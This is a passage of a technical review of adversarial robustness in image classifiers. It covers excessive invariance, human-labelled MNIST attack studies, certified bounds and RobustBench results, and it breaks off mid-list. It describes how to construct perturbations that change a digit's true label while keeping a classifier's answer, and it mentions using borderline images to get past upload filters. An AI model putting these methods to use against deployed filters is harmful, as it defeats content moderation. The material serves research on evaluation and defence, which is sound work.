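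Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, propose tolerance regions that vary with the input. The region around x consists of all points closer to x than to any differently labelled data. They prove that a classifier can keep the right label throughout these regions without losing any accuracy, and that no equally accurate classifier can have strictly larger regions around every input. Their classifier labels each point according to the nearest data, which puts its boundary halfway between the classes. Varying the radius removes the conflict between data points, but people may well draw the true boundary somewhere else, so invariance examples can remain in the gaps between them.

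If the radius is even slightly too large, a worse classifier can get the higher robust accuracy. Suppose half of all inputs sit at position 0 with label A, and half at position 1 with label B. At a radius of 0.49, a classifier that switches halfway is right throughout both neighbourhoods. At 0.51 the neighbourhoods overlap, and the best possible robust accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. The halfway classifier now scores 0%, while a classifier that answers A to everything achieves the best possible score, even though it mislabels half the inputs.

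Chowdhury and Urner prove that even when the classes are fully separated, a radius just above the safe range can make the classifier with the best robust accuracy disagree with the one with the best ordinary accuracy on half of all inputs. But they also prove that if every input has one definite label and only 1% of inputs lie within the chosen radius of the most accurate classifier's boundary, the two classifiers disagree on at most 1% of inputs.

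### What the usual score rewards

According to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), as the radius grows to cover the whole input space, the classifier with the best usual score becomes one that gives every input the same label, like the classifier that always answers A. If the score instead compares each answer with the true label of the altered input, the best classifier at any radius is the true labelling.

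Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of a successful attack in the literature. Depending on the definition, an attack succeeds if the classifier's answer on the changed input differs from its answer on the original input, from the original input's true label, or from the changed input's true label. All three definitions agree if the classifier was right on the original input and small changes never alter the true label. When small changes can alter it, only the definition that uses the changed input's true label guarantees that a successful attack has produced a real mistake.

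Diochnos and colleagues adopted that definition and proved that the problem remains. For any classifier that mislabels 1% of uniformly random 10,000-bit strings, changing about 117 well-chosen bits is enough to turn half of all such strings into ones the classifier gets wrong. Photographs aren't random strings, so this figure doesn't apply to them.

For very simple classifiers, we can calculate how far off the usual robust error is. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, study a case where the true boundary and the classifier's boundary are both flat and meet at an angle θ. They count only attacks that move an input parallel to the true boundary, which cannot change its true label. If the inputs follow a bell-curve distribution and the labels contain no noise, the error under these attacks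 at an ℓ2 budget ε equals the usual robust error at the smaller budget ε × sin θ.

That halves the budget at an angle of 30 degrees. At an angle of zero, the classifier is perfect, so no attack of this kind succeeds. The usual robust error is still above zero, because it counts inputs near the boundary that an attacker can push across both lines at once.

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, derive a limit that applies to any classifier. Let C be the largest change in the true label probabilities within the budget, averaged over inputs. If a classifier's usual robust error falls below C, its error against the true labels of the changed inputs must be at least C minus the usual error. In a one-dimensional example, C was about 0.12. Training reduced both errors until the usual one reached C, after which the other rose. When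 the budget is so small that true labels hardly ever change, C is close to zero and the two errors are nearly equal, but nobody can compute C for real photographs.

### Features that are too robust

If excessive tolerance is an error, one would expect it to lower a classifier's score on test data. Tramèr and colleagues built a small mathematical model to show why it may not. Each input belongs to one of two classes, z = +1 or z = −1, with equal probability, and consists of a list of numbers:

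- x1 is always z/2, so it is +1/2 or −1/2. Its sign is the true label.
- x2 is +1 or −1, and in the world at large it is nearly unrelated to the class. In the example that they suggest, it matches z 50.5% of the time.
- The remaining numbers are also nearly unrelated to the class.

Training and test data are cleaner than real-world data because someone has removed the unusual cases. In the model, this cleaning makes x2 match the class with probability (1 + 1/(1 + α))/2, where α is a small constant. This probability is always above 1 − α/2, and is 95.5% for α = 0.1.

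Now compare two classifiers, one that returns the sign of x1 and one that returns the sign of x2. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.99, an attacker can't change the sign of x2, because it is a full 1 away from zero. The x2 classifier therefore keeps its 95% accuracy under any attack. But x1 is only 1/2 away from zero. For an input with x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 1, the attacker can subtract 0.6 from x1, which makes it −0.1 and flips the true label. The x2 classifier still answers +1. The model also includes a few labelling mistakes, and the following table leaves them out:

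| Accuracy under the worst attack | Budget 0.4 | Budget 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 classifier, against the original label | 100% | 0% |
| x2 classifier, against the original label | about 95% | about 95% |
| x1 classifier, against the new true label | 100% | 100% |
| x2 classifier, against the new true label | about 95% | 0% |

At a budget of 0.4, the usual score ranks the two classifiers correctly. At 0.99, it gives the perfect classifier zero and ranks it below one that an attacker can defeat on every input. Adversarial training at that budget would push a network towards x2 for the same reason.

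Ordinary test data can't expose this, because it was cleaned in the same way as the training data. The x2 classifier is wrong on about one test input in twenty, which looks like a normal error rate, and no test input has an x1 of −0.1. Tramèr and colleagues suggest MNIST as a real example, since its digits are all centred and straightened. The number of bright pixels is probably a poor clue to whether a digit is an 8 in general, but in MNIST it is a fairly good one, even after ℓ∞ changes of 0.4. Even an unlimited number of digits prepared this way might never include an invariance example.

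Tramèr and colleagues also claim that, in this model, the most accurate classifier would be vulnerable to tiny changes in the remaining numbers. That doesn't follow from their definitions. Since x1 determines the true label and the labelling mistakes are random, the other numbers add no information, and the most accurate classifier is the x1 classifier. The model shows that too large a budget does harm, but it doesn't show that ordinary training makes a classifier vulnerable to tiny changes.

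Augmentation could help here if the developer knows which features are irrelevant. If the training program replaces x2 and the remaining numbers with random values and keeps the label, the x2 classifier is right only half the time, while the x1 classifier is unaffected. At a budget of 0.99, no classifier could then score above 50% on the altered data, so the developer would notice that the budget is too large. With real images, it is hard to know what to randomise.

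A classifier can get a near-perfect test score and still make both kinds of error. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example using points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores ten of its coordinates. It is almost always right on random points. But an attacker can move a typical point from the inner sphere to the outer one by adding about 0.7 in the ignored coordinates, and the classifier's output will not change.

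An attacker who starts with a point on the outer sphere can shift length from the visible coordinates into the ignored ones. The point stays on the outer sphere, but the classifier now assigns it to the inner one. Invariance attacks work only from the inner sphere and sensitivity attacks only from the outer one, so a test that tries only one kind misses the attacks that start from the other sphere.

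### Classes that contain too many inputs

In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues offered a different account of why classifiers fail. They found that the images an ordinary network confidently assigns to a class vary along nearly every available dimension, far more than real photographs do. They argue that a set this large comes close to every possible image, so a small change can turn any photograph of a dog into an image the network confidently classifies as a cat.

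They support the link between a class's dimension and its distance from an image with a simplified model, in which the class is a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional space. The average squared distance from a random image to the class is then (D − d)/6, plus a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size. For CIFAR-10, this falls from about 500 for a class with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all D dimensions, so the ℓ2 distance falls from about 22 to about 7. But an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of at most 1.74, so the simplified model alone can't explain why attacks within that budget succeed.

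The measurements on real networks are more persuasive. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had classes of lower dimension, and random images were further from those classes, although none of the networks had been trained to reduce the dimension. Even the most robust networks averaged about 250 dimensions per class. Most images sampled from the classes looked like noise, but a few from the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks were recognisable animals. These measurements show only a correlation, and only the simplified model ties dimension directly to distance.

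Salvatore and colleagues thus explain excessive sensitivity, not the excessive tolerance that Tramèr and colleagues explain. The noise images that fill the oversized classes have the true label ⊥, so they aren't invariance examples. A network could learn to reject all of them and still call the 7 with the added bar a "1". Both accounts may be right, but a developer who lowered the dimension would still not know which radius to choose.

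### Whether the budgets in use are small enough

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) make the strongest argument that current budgets are safe. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between each training image and the nearest one with a different label, excluding a handful of duplicated or very noisy images. Their datasets included SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses only some of ImageNet's classes.

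| Dataset | Typical budget | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

If any two classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class is right throughout a radius r around every data point. For example, an altered cat picture within r of the original is at least r away from every dog picture. All four budgets are below this limit of half the distance between classes, so robustness at these budgets need not reduce accuracy on these images. Yang and colleagues conclude that networks lose accuracy in robust training because of the training methods, not the data.

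The theorem shows only that such a classifier exists. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) reports that networks on CIFAR-10 reached their best overall accuracy with a training radius less than a fifth of the value that class separation would suggest.

More importantly, Yang and colleagues measured distances between images in a dataset, whereas ε*(x) depends on how much an image must change before people label it differently. On MNIST, half the distance between classes is 0.37, but Tramèr and colleagues found digits that people relabelled after changes of only 0.3. A nearest-class classifier would keep the old label on those altered digits and still get a perfect score on the dataset.

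None of these proofs gives a value of ε*(x) for a photograph, so they don't show whether 8/255 is too large. For a clear picture it probably isn't, since no colour value changes by more than about 3% of its range. A picture that people already find borderline can have a much smaller ε*(x). Such pictures are rare in tidy datasets, but someone trying to get past an upload filter can start from one.

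## Experiments on handwritten digits judged by people

The proofs show that a classifier with too wide a tolerance must make invariance errors, but not how often real classifiers make them. Human judges are needed to measure how often this happens. Most of this work has used MNIST's handwritten digits, which are quick to label, and networks can learn to withstand much larger changes to them than to photographs.

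### Different images with identical scores

Jacobsen and colleagues gave the first demonstration in 2018, using networks that can run backwards. An ordinary network discards information, so nobody can recover the image from its scores. Theirs turns an image of d numbers into d outputs without losing any information. With C classes, C of the outputs are the class scores, and the label depends only on these. The other d − C outputs, called nuisance variables, should hold only details that don't matter to the label, such as the slant of a digit.

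One experiment tested whether the nuisance variables held only irrelevant details. It combined the scores from one image with the nuisance variables from another and ran the network backwards to produce a new image. The new image had exactly the first image's scores but looked like the second, so the nuisance variables also held information about the class. Almost any image content could be combined with any set of scores in this way, both on MNIST and on ImageNet, where the probabilities of all 1,000 classes stayed the same.

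The ImageNet network was about as accurate as three standard ones, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with their 24.7% to 30.4%. An ordinary network also failed when gradient descent was used to search for a matching image, so the failure isn't caused by running a network backwards. However, these changes had no size limit, and the evidence was sample pictures, not labels from a panel of people.

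### A training objective against invariance

Jacobsen and colleagues blamed the usual loss, cross-entropy. It is already low when the scores predict the label, so a network that has found one reliable clue has little reason to use any others. They added a second classifier that tries to guess the label from the nuisance variables. With θ for the network's parameters and φ for the second classifier's, training looks for

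the minimum over θ of the maximum over φ of (loss of the label read from the scores − loss of the label read from the nuisance variables).

Training adjusts φ so that the second classifier predicts the label from the nuisance variables as accurately as possible. It adjusts θ to make the network's scores accurate and the second classifier's predictions poor. This moves information about the label out of the nuisance variables and into the scores. Another term in the loss keeps training stable. After training, swapping nuisance variables changed the style of a digit but not which digit it was.

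They also built a test in which a network could cheat. Each training digit had one extra pixel whose position gave away its class, and the test digits lacked that pixel. In a harder version, each class had its own background texture during training, and the test images had random ones. The table gives error rates on the test digits:

| Network and loss | Extra pixel removed | Textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|
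| Ordinary network, usual loss | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, usual loss | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, new objective | 34.7% | 60.0% |

Jacobsen and colleagues report improvements of about 38 and 28 percentage points, but they compared the new objective with a different network. On the same network, the objective lowered the error by 22 and 14 points, which is a real gain, although the network still mislabelled at least a third of the digits. The researchers didn't report whether the objective also protects against sensitivity examples.

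### Turning one digit into another within a budget

In 2019, Jacobsen and colleagues limited the size of the change. Their simplest example is a classifier that first turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black. An attacker starts with a purely black-and-white 1 and may change each pixel by at most 0.4 (an ℓ∞ limit). The attacker can raise black pixels to 0.4 and lower white ones to 0.6, but the classifier's first step restores them all, so its answer never changes. A person sees new grey strokes of brightness 0.4 beside the original stroke, faded to 0.6, and may read a 4.

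Few classifiers are so easy to analyse, so the team also wrote a program that searches for such images, and Tramèr and colleagues used it for a larger study in 2020. For an ℓ0 budget, the program does the following:

1. Take a test digit, say an 8, and collect the training images of every other digit.
2. Make copies of them, rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to six pixels, slanted by up to 20% or resized by up to 50%. These changes should leave the labels alone.
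3. Find the copy that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. It might be a 3.
4. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the brightness range, and group them into clusters.
5. Apply every combination of clusters to the 8, and keep the result that an image-generating network rates as most like a real digit.

The last two steps remove changes that don't help. Turning an 8 into a 3 mostly requires erasing part of the left side, and the program can leave other small differences between the images alone. Removing these changes halved the number of changed pixels on average. The successful images differed from the originals in about 26 of their 784 pixels.

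The ℓ∞ version is simpler because the limit applies to each pixel separately. The researchers chose suitable target digits in advance, such as a 7 or a 4 for a 1. The program finds the nearest aligned image of the target digit and moves each pixel's value towards that image's value by at most ε. With ε = 0.3, a pixel at 0.1 whose target is 0.9 moves to 0.4.

Neither version uses a classifier to generate the images, so the same images can test any number of classifiers. This reduces the human labelling needed, but an attacker who tailored the images to one classifier might cause more errors. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the budget.

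### How people labelled the altered digits

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a label other than the original. Everyone agreed on the label for 98 out of 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

| Change | Images whose label people changed |
|---|---|
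| ℓ0, automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

These rates give a rough idea of ε*(x), the size of the smallest change that alters the true label. In ℓ∞, ε*(x) is at most 0.4 for nearly nine in ten of the hand-edited digits, and at most 0.3 for about a quarter of them. The program missed many possible changes at 0.4, so its 37% is a poor estimate of how many digits can be turned into another class within that limit.

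Tramèr and colleagues report ℓ0 results that add up to 107 images out of 100. People changed the label of 55, kept it for 34 and reached no consensus on 18. The text of the 2019 paper gives 48 instead of 55, which makes the total 100, and 14% instead of 21% for the automated ℓ∞ attack at 0.3. The higher figures may come from a looser rule, the most common answer, which the researchers used to choose images for testing classifiers. If so, the rates under the 70% rule would be 48% and 14%.

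### Defended classifiers agreed with people less often

Tramèr and colleagues then tested whether an undefended network and five defended classifiers changed their labels when the digit changed. Two of the five used adversarial training with PGD, one against ℓ∞ changes up to 0.3 and the other against ℓ2 changes up to 2. ABS learns a separate model of what each digit looks like and picks the digit whose model fits best. Binary-ABS does the same after turning each pixel black or white. The fifth, ℓ0 Sparse, uses a Fourier transform to resist changes to a few pixels.

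In the table, "robust accuracy" is the usual score against sensitivity attacks, with a budget of 25 pixels for ℓ0. "Agreement" is the share of successfully altered images that the classifier gave the same new label as people did.

| Classifier | ℓ0: robust accuracy | ℓ0: agreement | ℓ∞ of 0.4: robust accuracy | ℓ∞ of 0.4: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% | 0% | 51% |
| ℓ0 Sparse | 45% | 38% | 0% | 27% |
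| ABS | 43% | 58% | 0% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 47% | 60% | 8% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 0% | 56% | 7% | 16% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 40% | 27% | 0% | 19% |

All five defended classifiers agreed with people less often than the undefended network did. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, Binary-ABS had by far the best robust accuracy, but it missed the new digit 92% of the time. At a budget of 0.3, the two most robust classifiers were the one trained with PGD on ℓ∞ changes, with a robust accuracy of 92%, and Binary-ABS, with 77%. Neither agreed with people on any altered image, while the undefended network agreed on 33%.

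Tramèr and colleagues conclude that more robust classifiers disagree with people more, but this pattern does not hold consistently across these different designs. ABS and the ℓ2-trained network have similar robust accuracy against ℓ0 attacks, but ABS agreed with people about twice as often. The undefended network also missed many of the new digits, so defences worsen invariance errors but do not cause all of them.

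### A valid proof and wrong answers

A certificate may not rule out such errors. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a digit classifier with a mixture of interval bounds and tighter linear bounds. At ε = 0.4, they proved that 87% of the test images keep their correct label under every allowed change.

Tramèr and colleagues ran this classifier on all 100 of their automated images at 0.4, including those that had not changed the label people chose. It returned the original label for 96 of them, but its label matched people's for only 63%. On the 50 hand-made images, its label matched people's 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would.

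The proof is still correct because it uses the unaltered image's label as the correct label for every altered version. The 87% is therefore a guaranteed accuracy only if no change within 0.4 alters the true label.

The scores of 63% and 12% mainly measure how well the attacks worked on people. People gave a different label to 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-made ones, so a program that always returned the original label would also have scored 63% and 12%. The classifier could score lower on the hand-made images without behaving any worse, because it kept its original answer, as the proof guaranteed for most images, while people changed theirs more often.

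### Larger training budgets and added rotation

Comparing unrelated defences does not show whether the errors come from the tolerance itself or from some other feature of the design, so Tramèr and colleagues trained the same network with different ℓ∞ budgets, from 0 to 0.4. Robust accuracy against a PGD attack of size 0.3 was 0%, 6%, 92% and 93% for training budgets of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. But as the training budget grew, the networks agreed less often with people on the altered images. The researchers found the same trade-off for ℓ0 changes, using networks trained with limits on the total change in brightness across all pixels.

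The training also did harm at sizes of change where it gave little protection. A network trained at 0.2 has almost no resistance to ordinary attacks of size 0.3, yet it missed changes of digit at 0.3 and 0.4 more often than an undefended network did. Even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 were somewhat worse than the undefended one. A developer who picks a small budget therefore can't assume that the training won't affect how the classifier handles larger changes.

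According to Tramèr and colleagues' theory, augmentation should help by making an excessive budget harder to satisfy. They tested this by training against an attacker who slightly rotates and shifts each digit, then adds an ℓ∞ change. For every training image, they tried ten random rotations and shifts, ran 40 PGD steps from each, and kept the most damaging result.

Rotating and shifting the digits brings the classes closer together, because a suitably shifted 3 can lie very near an 8. At a large budget, the network would have to give different answers to nearly the same image. High robust accuracy became harder to reach as the budget grew. At budgets of 0.25 and above, training failed unless the researchers started at 0.2 and raised the budget in steps. The resulting networks agreed with people more often than those trained without rotation and shifting, but those trained with large budgets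 still did worse than an undefended network.

### Training on altered digits with new labels

A more direct remedy is to put invariance examples into the training data with their new labels. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tried this in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, using 500 digits from the automated attack. Ten people labelled them, and each digit's most common answer became its training label.

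Human labels were essential. When the researchers used the labels the program supplied, an ordinary network's accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%. With human labels, it was 95.0%.

The next table compares three ways of training the same design. The last column gives agreement with people on 100 hand-made images from the 2020 study. These figures can't be compared with the agreement figures for that study's six classifiers, because those cover only images whose label people had changed.

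| Training | Unaltered digits | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ of 0.3 | Agreement on hand-made images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, with invariance examples | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Another team also found that adversarial training made a network miss more changes that turned one digit into another. Mixing the invariance examples into the training recovered 13 points of agreement but lowered robust accuracy by about 10 points. Adding them after adversarial training had finished gave a robust accuracy of 52.1% and an agreement of 67.0%, both worse than training on everything at once.

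The best network depends on the attacks it will face. Suppose a share ψ of them are invariance examples and the rest are sensitivity examples. The mixed network gets 0.71ψ + 0.79(1 − ψ) of them right, which beats adversarial training when ψ is above 43% and ordinary training when ψ is below 90%. Few developers will know ψ, since attackers can change their mix once they learn which defence is in place.

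The scores also fluctuated during training. At one point the mixed network reached 87% robust accuracy and 76% agreement, which would make the trade-off look mild. But a developer can't use the test scores to pick such a point, and would need a separate set of human-labelled images.

### Are the samples too small?

The human study was small. Forty people each judged 50 altered digits, giving 2,000 judgements over at least 350 images, so a typical image had at most six judges. For an image with five judges, the 70% rule requires at least four to agree. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, collected far more judgements, 116,715 from 246 people, on 19,943 artificial digits made to lie near classifiers' boundaries. People gave mixed answers to more than half of these digits. Some altered digits evidently have no single true label, and with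 only a few judges, such an image can easily fall on the wrong side of a 70% threshold.

However, the main results would hold even if the measured rates were off by a good deal. With 50 hand-made images, the observed 88% is compatible with a true rate between about 76% and 95%, and even at 76%, people would usually have seen a new digit.

Comparisons between classifiers rest on fewer images. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, only 21 altered digits remained for testing, so the undefended network's 33% represents seven images, compared with none for the PGD network. If the two networks were equally good, all seven differences would go in the same direction about once in 64 times.

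The choice of undefended network is a bigger weakness. The 2019 paper used a different one, which agreed with people on 54% of the ℓ0 images and none of the ℓ∞ images, compared with 80% and 33% for the network used in 2020. On the ℓ0 images, the 2019 network did no better than ABS or the ℓ∞-trained network. The claim that every defended classifier is worse than an undefended one therefore depends on which undefended network is used. The series of networks trained with growing budgets and the comparison by Rauter and colleagues don't have this problem, because the design stayed the same in both.

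### Are digits too simple?

Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that MNIST is an unusual test. Its pixels are nearly all black or white, and its classes are well separated. They chose it because it was the only image task on which networks withstood large changes. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 or 0.4 is roughly ten times the usual 8/255 for colour photographs, so the error rates on digits don't apply to photographs at the smaller budget.

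Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, add that handwriting is special because human movement produces it. They generated 720 images, each of which two of nine classifiers confidently labelled as different digits, and had 30 people rate these and 100 ordinary digits. No classifier predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did. But a network with adversarial training in ℓ2 came closer to people's ratings than an undefended one, while an ℓ∞-trained network did not. The generated images began as random noise, with no limit on how far they could be changed. Adversarial training can apparently make a classifier more human-like on strange images and still make it fail to detect a small change that turns one digit into another.

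The simplicity of digits can also help the classifier. Wei and colleagues found it harder to make people disagree about digits than about photographs. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, made very large changes to images while keeping a classifier's answer and confidence intact. A second, separately trained network still correctly labelled 94% of the most heavily altered digits, but only 49% of the CIFAR-10 images. In a pilot, five people recognised only about 8% of the most altered CIFAR-10 images. These aren't invariance examples, because an unrecognisable picture has no new true label, and the second network is an imperfect stand-in for a human judge. But the results do suggest that digits are not an unusually easy target for attacks that change a picture while keeping the classifier's answer the same. Adversarial training didn't protect against these changes on CIFAR-10,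 where the attack succeeded every time against a network with 45% robust accuracy.

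## Tests on photographs, graphs and text

People gave many handwritten digits a different label after changes of 0.3 or 0.4 per pixel, roughly ten times what tests on colour photographs allow. Researchers have some evidence that a photograph's correct label can also change within the usual limit for photographs, but they have barely tested how classifiers respond when this happens. The evidence is clearer for graphs and text, where one edit can change the meaning.

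### How photograph classifiers score

RobustBench, the public ranking of robust classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its main test and lowers a model's score if someone later finds a stronger attack. Huang, Chen and Lin explain in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) that the ranking excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation while classifying, because attacks tailored to such defences often break them. This rules out randomized smoothing, and the competitive entries all rely on adversarial training.

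*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) averaged the scores of all 186 robust models in the ranking. CIFAR-100 contains the same kind of small pictures as CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.

| Photographs and budget | Models | Mean accuracy, no attack | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
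| ImageNet, ℓ∞ of 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

In April 2026, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 was 73.71%. The network that holds this record dates from 2024 and labels 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. In July 2026, Bunzel found no newer entry in that part of the ranking. The network of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, and an ordinary network has 0%.

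Two higher figures come from tests that aren't comparable. A method called MeanSparse adds a filtering step to the internal features of the record-holding network, which raises its accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28%. Bunzel, who uses only AutoAttack figures, therefore lists it as the most robust model. But an attack that replaces the filtering step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients lowers the accuracy to 73.10%, below that of the network without the filter. The step evidently hindered AutoAttack without making the classifier more robust.

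In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) tested another modified version of the same network, replacing the final layer with one that measures how far an image's features are from a typical example of each class. Under Wang's own set of attacks on a quarter of the test images, the modified network scored 76.4% and the unmodified one 74.1%. However, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. Wang's explanation is that a distance-based layer reacts less to every change in the features, including the real differences between classes.

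### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, built the record-holding network while investigating why robust accuracy had stayed so low. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million computer-generated images, and fitted a formula to the results. For generated images as good as real ones, the formula is

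loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. A larger network shrinks the term with N and more images shrink the term with D, but E remains. Converted into accuracy, it puts the ceiling near 90%. Even with unlimited data, the team estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time.

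The ceiling might have come from a fault in the formula, or from some attacked images being impossible to label correctly. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of the 10,000 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their network. Three team members and OpenAI's GPT-4 sorted the altered images into the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then did the same with the originals.

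On average, the people labelled about 64% of the altered images correctly. If they also labelled the 7,371 images that did not fool the network correctly, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%. GPT-4 labelled 44% of the altered images correctly, which would give it an accuracy of 85.31% on the same assumption.

The human figure is very close to the predicted ceiling, but this may be a coincidence. The team reports that people were 25% less accurate on the altered images than on the originals. People must therefore have mislabelled about 11% of the originals if that 25% is in percentage points, or about 15% if it is relative. So a third or more of their errors on the altered images would probably have occurred without any attack. However, the attacks targeted the network, and attacks aimed at people might have fooled them more often.

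The team then separated images that had become impossible to label correctly from those that were only hard. They called an altered image valid if at least two of the four judges labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images, about 7% of the test set. On 39% of these, which the team called deceptive, most of the judges gave the same wrong answer as the network. The others were ambiguous and showed no clear object.

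These numbers are rough because there were only three judges, all from the team that built the network. Still, they are good evidence that a change of 8/255 can alter the true label of a CIFAR-10 picture. The pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, and many are unclear even before the change.

### Marked wrong for agreeing with people

Robust accuracy counts the original label as correct even on the deceptive images. If an attack turns a picture of a horse into one that people call a deer, a network that answers "deer" is marked wrong and one that still answers "horse" is marked right. The more tolerant network can therefore score higher even when its answer is worse.

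About 284 of the 10,000 test images were deceptive. Counting the network's answers on them as correct would have raised its score from 73.71% to about 76.5%. Bartoldson and colleagues removed all 727 invalid images from the test, which raised the network's score to 79.49% and the estimated score for people to 96.46%.

The problem probably grows as networks improve. An attack on an ordinary network can exploit patterns that people don't see. If a network relies on mostly the same features as people do, changes that fool it are more likely to fool people too. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which images made to fool a robust network misled people more easily than images made to fool an ordinary one.

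A score above 90% is mathematically possible. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10 images imply that some classifier could keep the original label at this budget for nearly every image. But to score far above the human figure, it would have to keep that label on images that people have relabelled, so training a classifier to gain the last ten points would train it to make invariance errors.

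This may already happen to some extent during training. Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary results in which the attacks used for adversarial training also produced invalid images. The network then learns to label an altered image of a horse as a horse, whatever the image now looks like.

But none of this shows that the record-holding network makes such errors at 8/255. The judges saw only images on which the network had changed its answer. Any invariance examples would be among the 7,371 images on which it kept its answer, and nobody showed those to people. Even a check of those images might have missed most invariance examples, because AutoAttack doesn't search for changes that alter what people see. A direct test would need an attack like the one on digits, followed by human labelling. Until someone runs that test, the evidence for excess tolerance on photographs at the usual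 budgets is indirect.

### Whether people notice the change

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, found that people usually noticed changes of 8/255, a budget that researchers often justify by saying that people can't see such a change. The 330 participants each saw 50 photographs of birds, 224 pixels on each side, and judged whether each one had been altered. They recognised more than 80% of the images altered by 8/255 and a majority of those altered by 4/255, but did poorly at 1/255 and 2/255.

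The task was easier than it would be in practice because the participants first saw examples of altered images, and each set of 50 contained the same ten birds in five versions, one of them unaltered. A moderator who sees a picture once, with nothing to compare it with, would probably notice less.

The type of attack also affects how often people notice the alterations. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people who knew to look for alterations viewed 25 altered and 25 unaltered images. They flagged 27.4% of the images altered by up to 8/255 and 42% of those altered by up to 16/255. A second experiment compared four attacks at 16/255, and people flagged 84% of the images from the most visible attack and about 30% from the two least visible.

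However, a person may see speckles on a photograph of a sparrow and still call it a sparrow. Someone who never saw the original may also accept an altered picture as an ordinary photograph of something else. Studies of whether people notice alterations therefore can't settle whether 8/255 is small enough to preserve the true label.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes a demonstration that does concern labels. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two pictures altered by at most 8/255 and a short list of classes. Most of the audience called an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain. The classifier changed its answers in the same way, so neither picture was an invariance example. This is an anecdote about two selected pictures, with no vote counts or comparison group. It suggests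 that such small alterations can change the labels people give, but doesn't show how often this happens.

Fort's note is mainly about a mistake that anyone looking for label changes could make. Another team had attacked his defence in up to 20 rounds and limited each round to 8/255, but had measured each change from the previous round's image instead of the original, so the total change could reach 160/255. To show that a picture changed its label within a budget, a tester has to check the changed picture's distance from the original.

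### Comparing robust classifiers with people

Reznik and colleagues compared four robust ImageNet classifiers with people on larger pictures, without any budget. To get one classifier to answer "lion" and another "container ship", for example, a search program varied the settings of an image generator:

1. It tried 22 settings at a time and had both classifiers score the resulting pictures.
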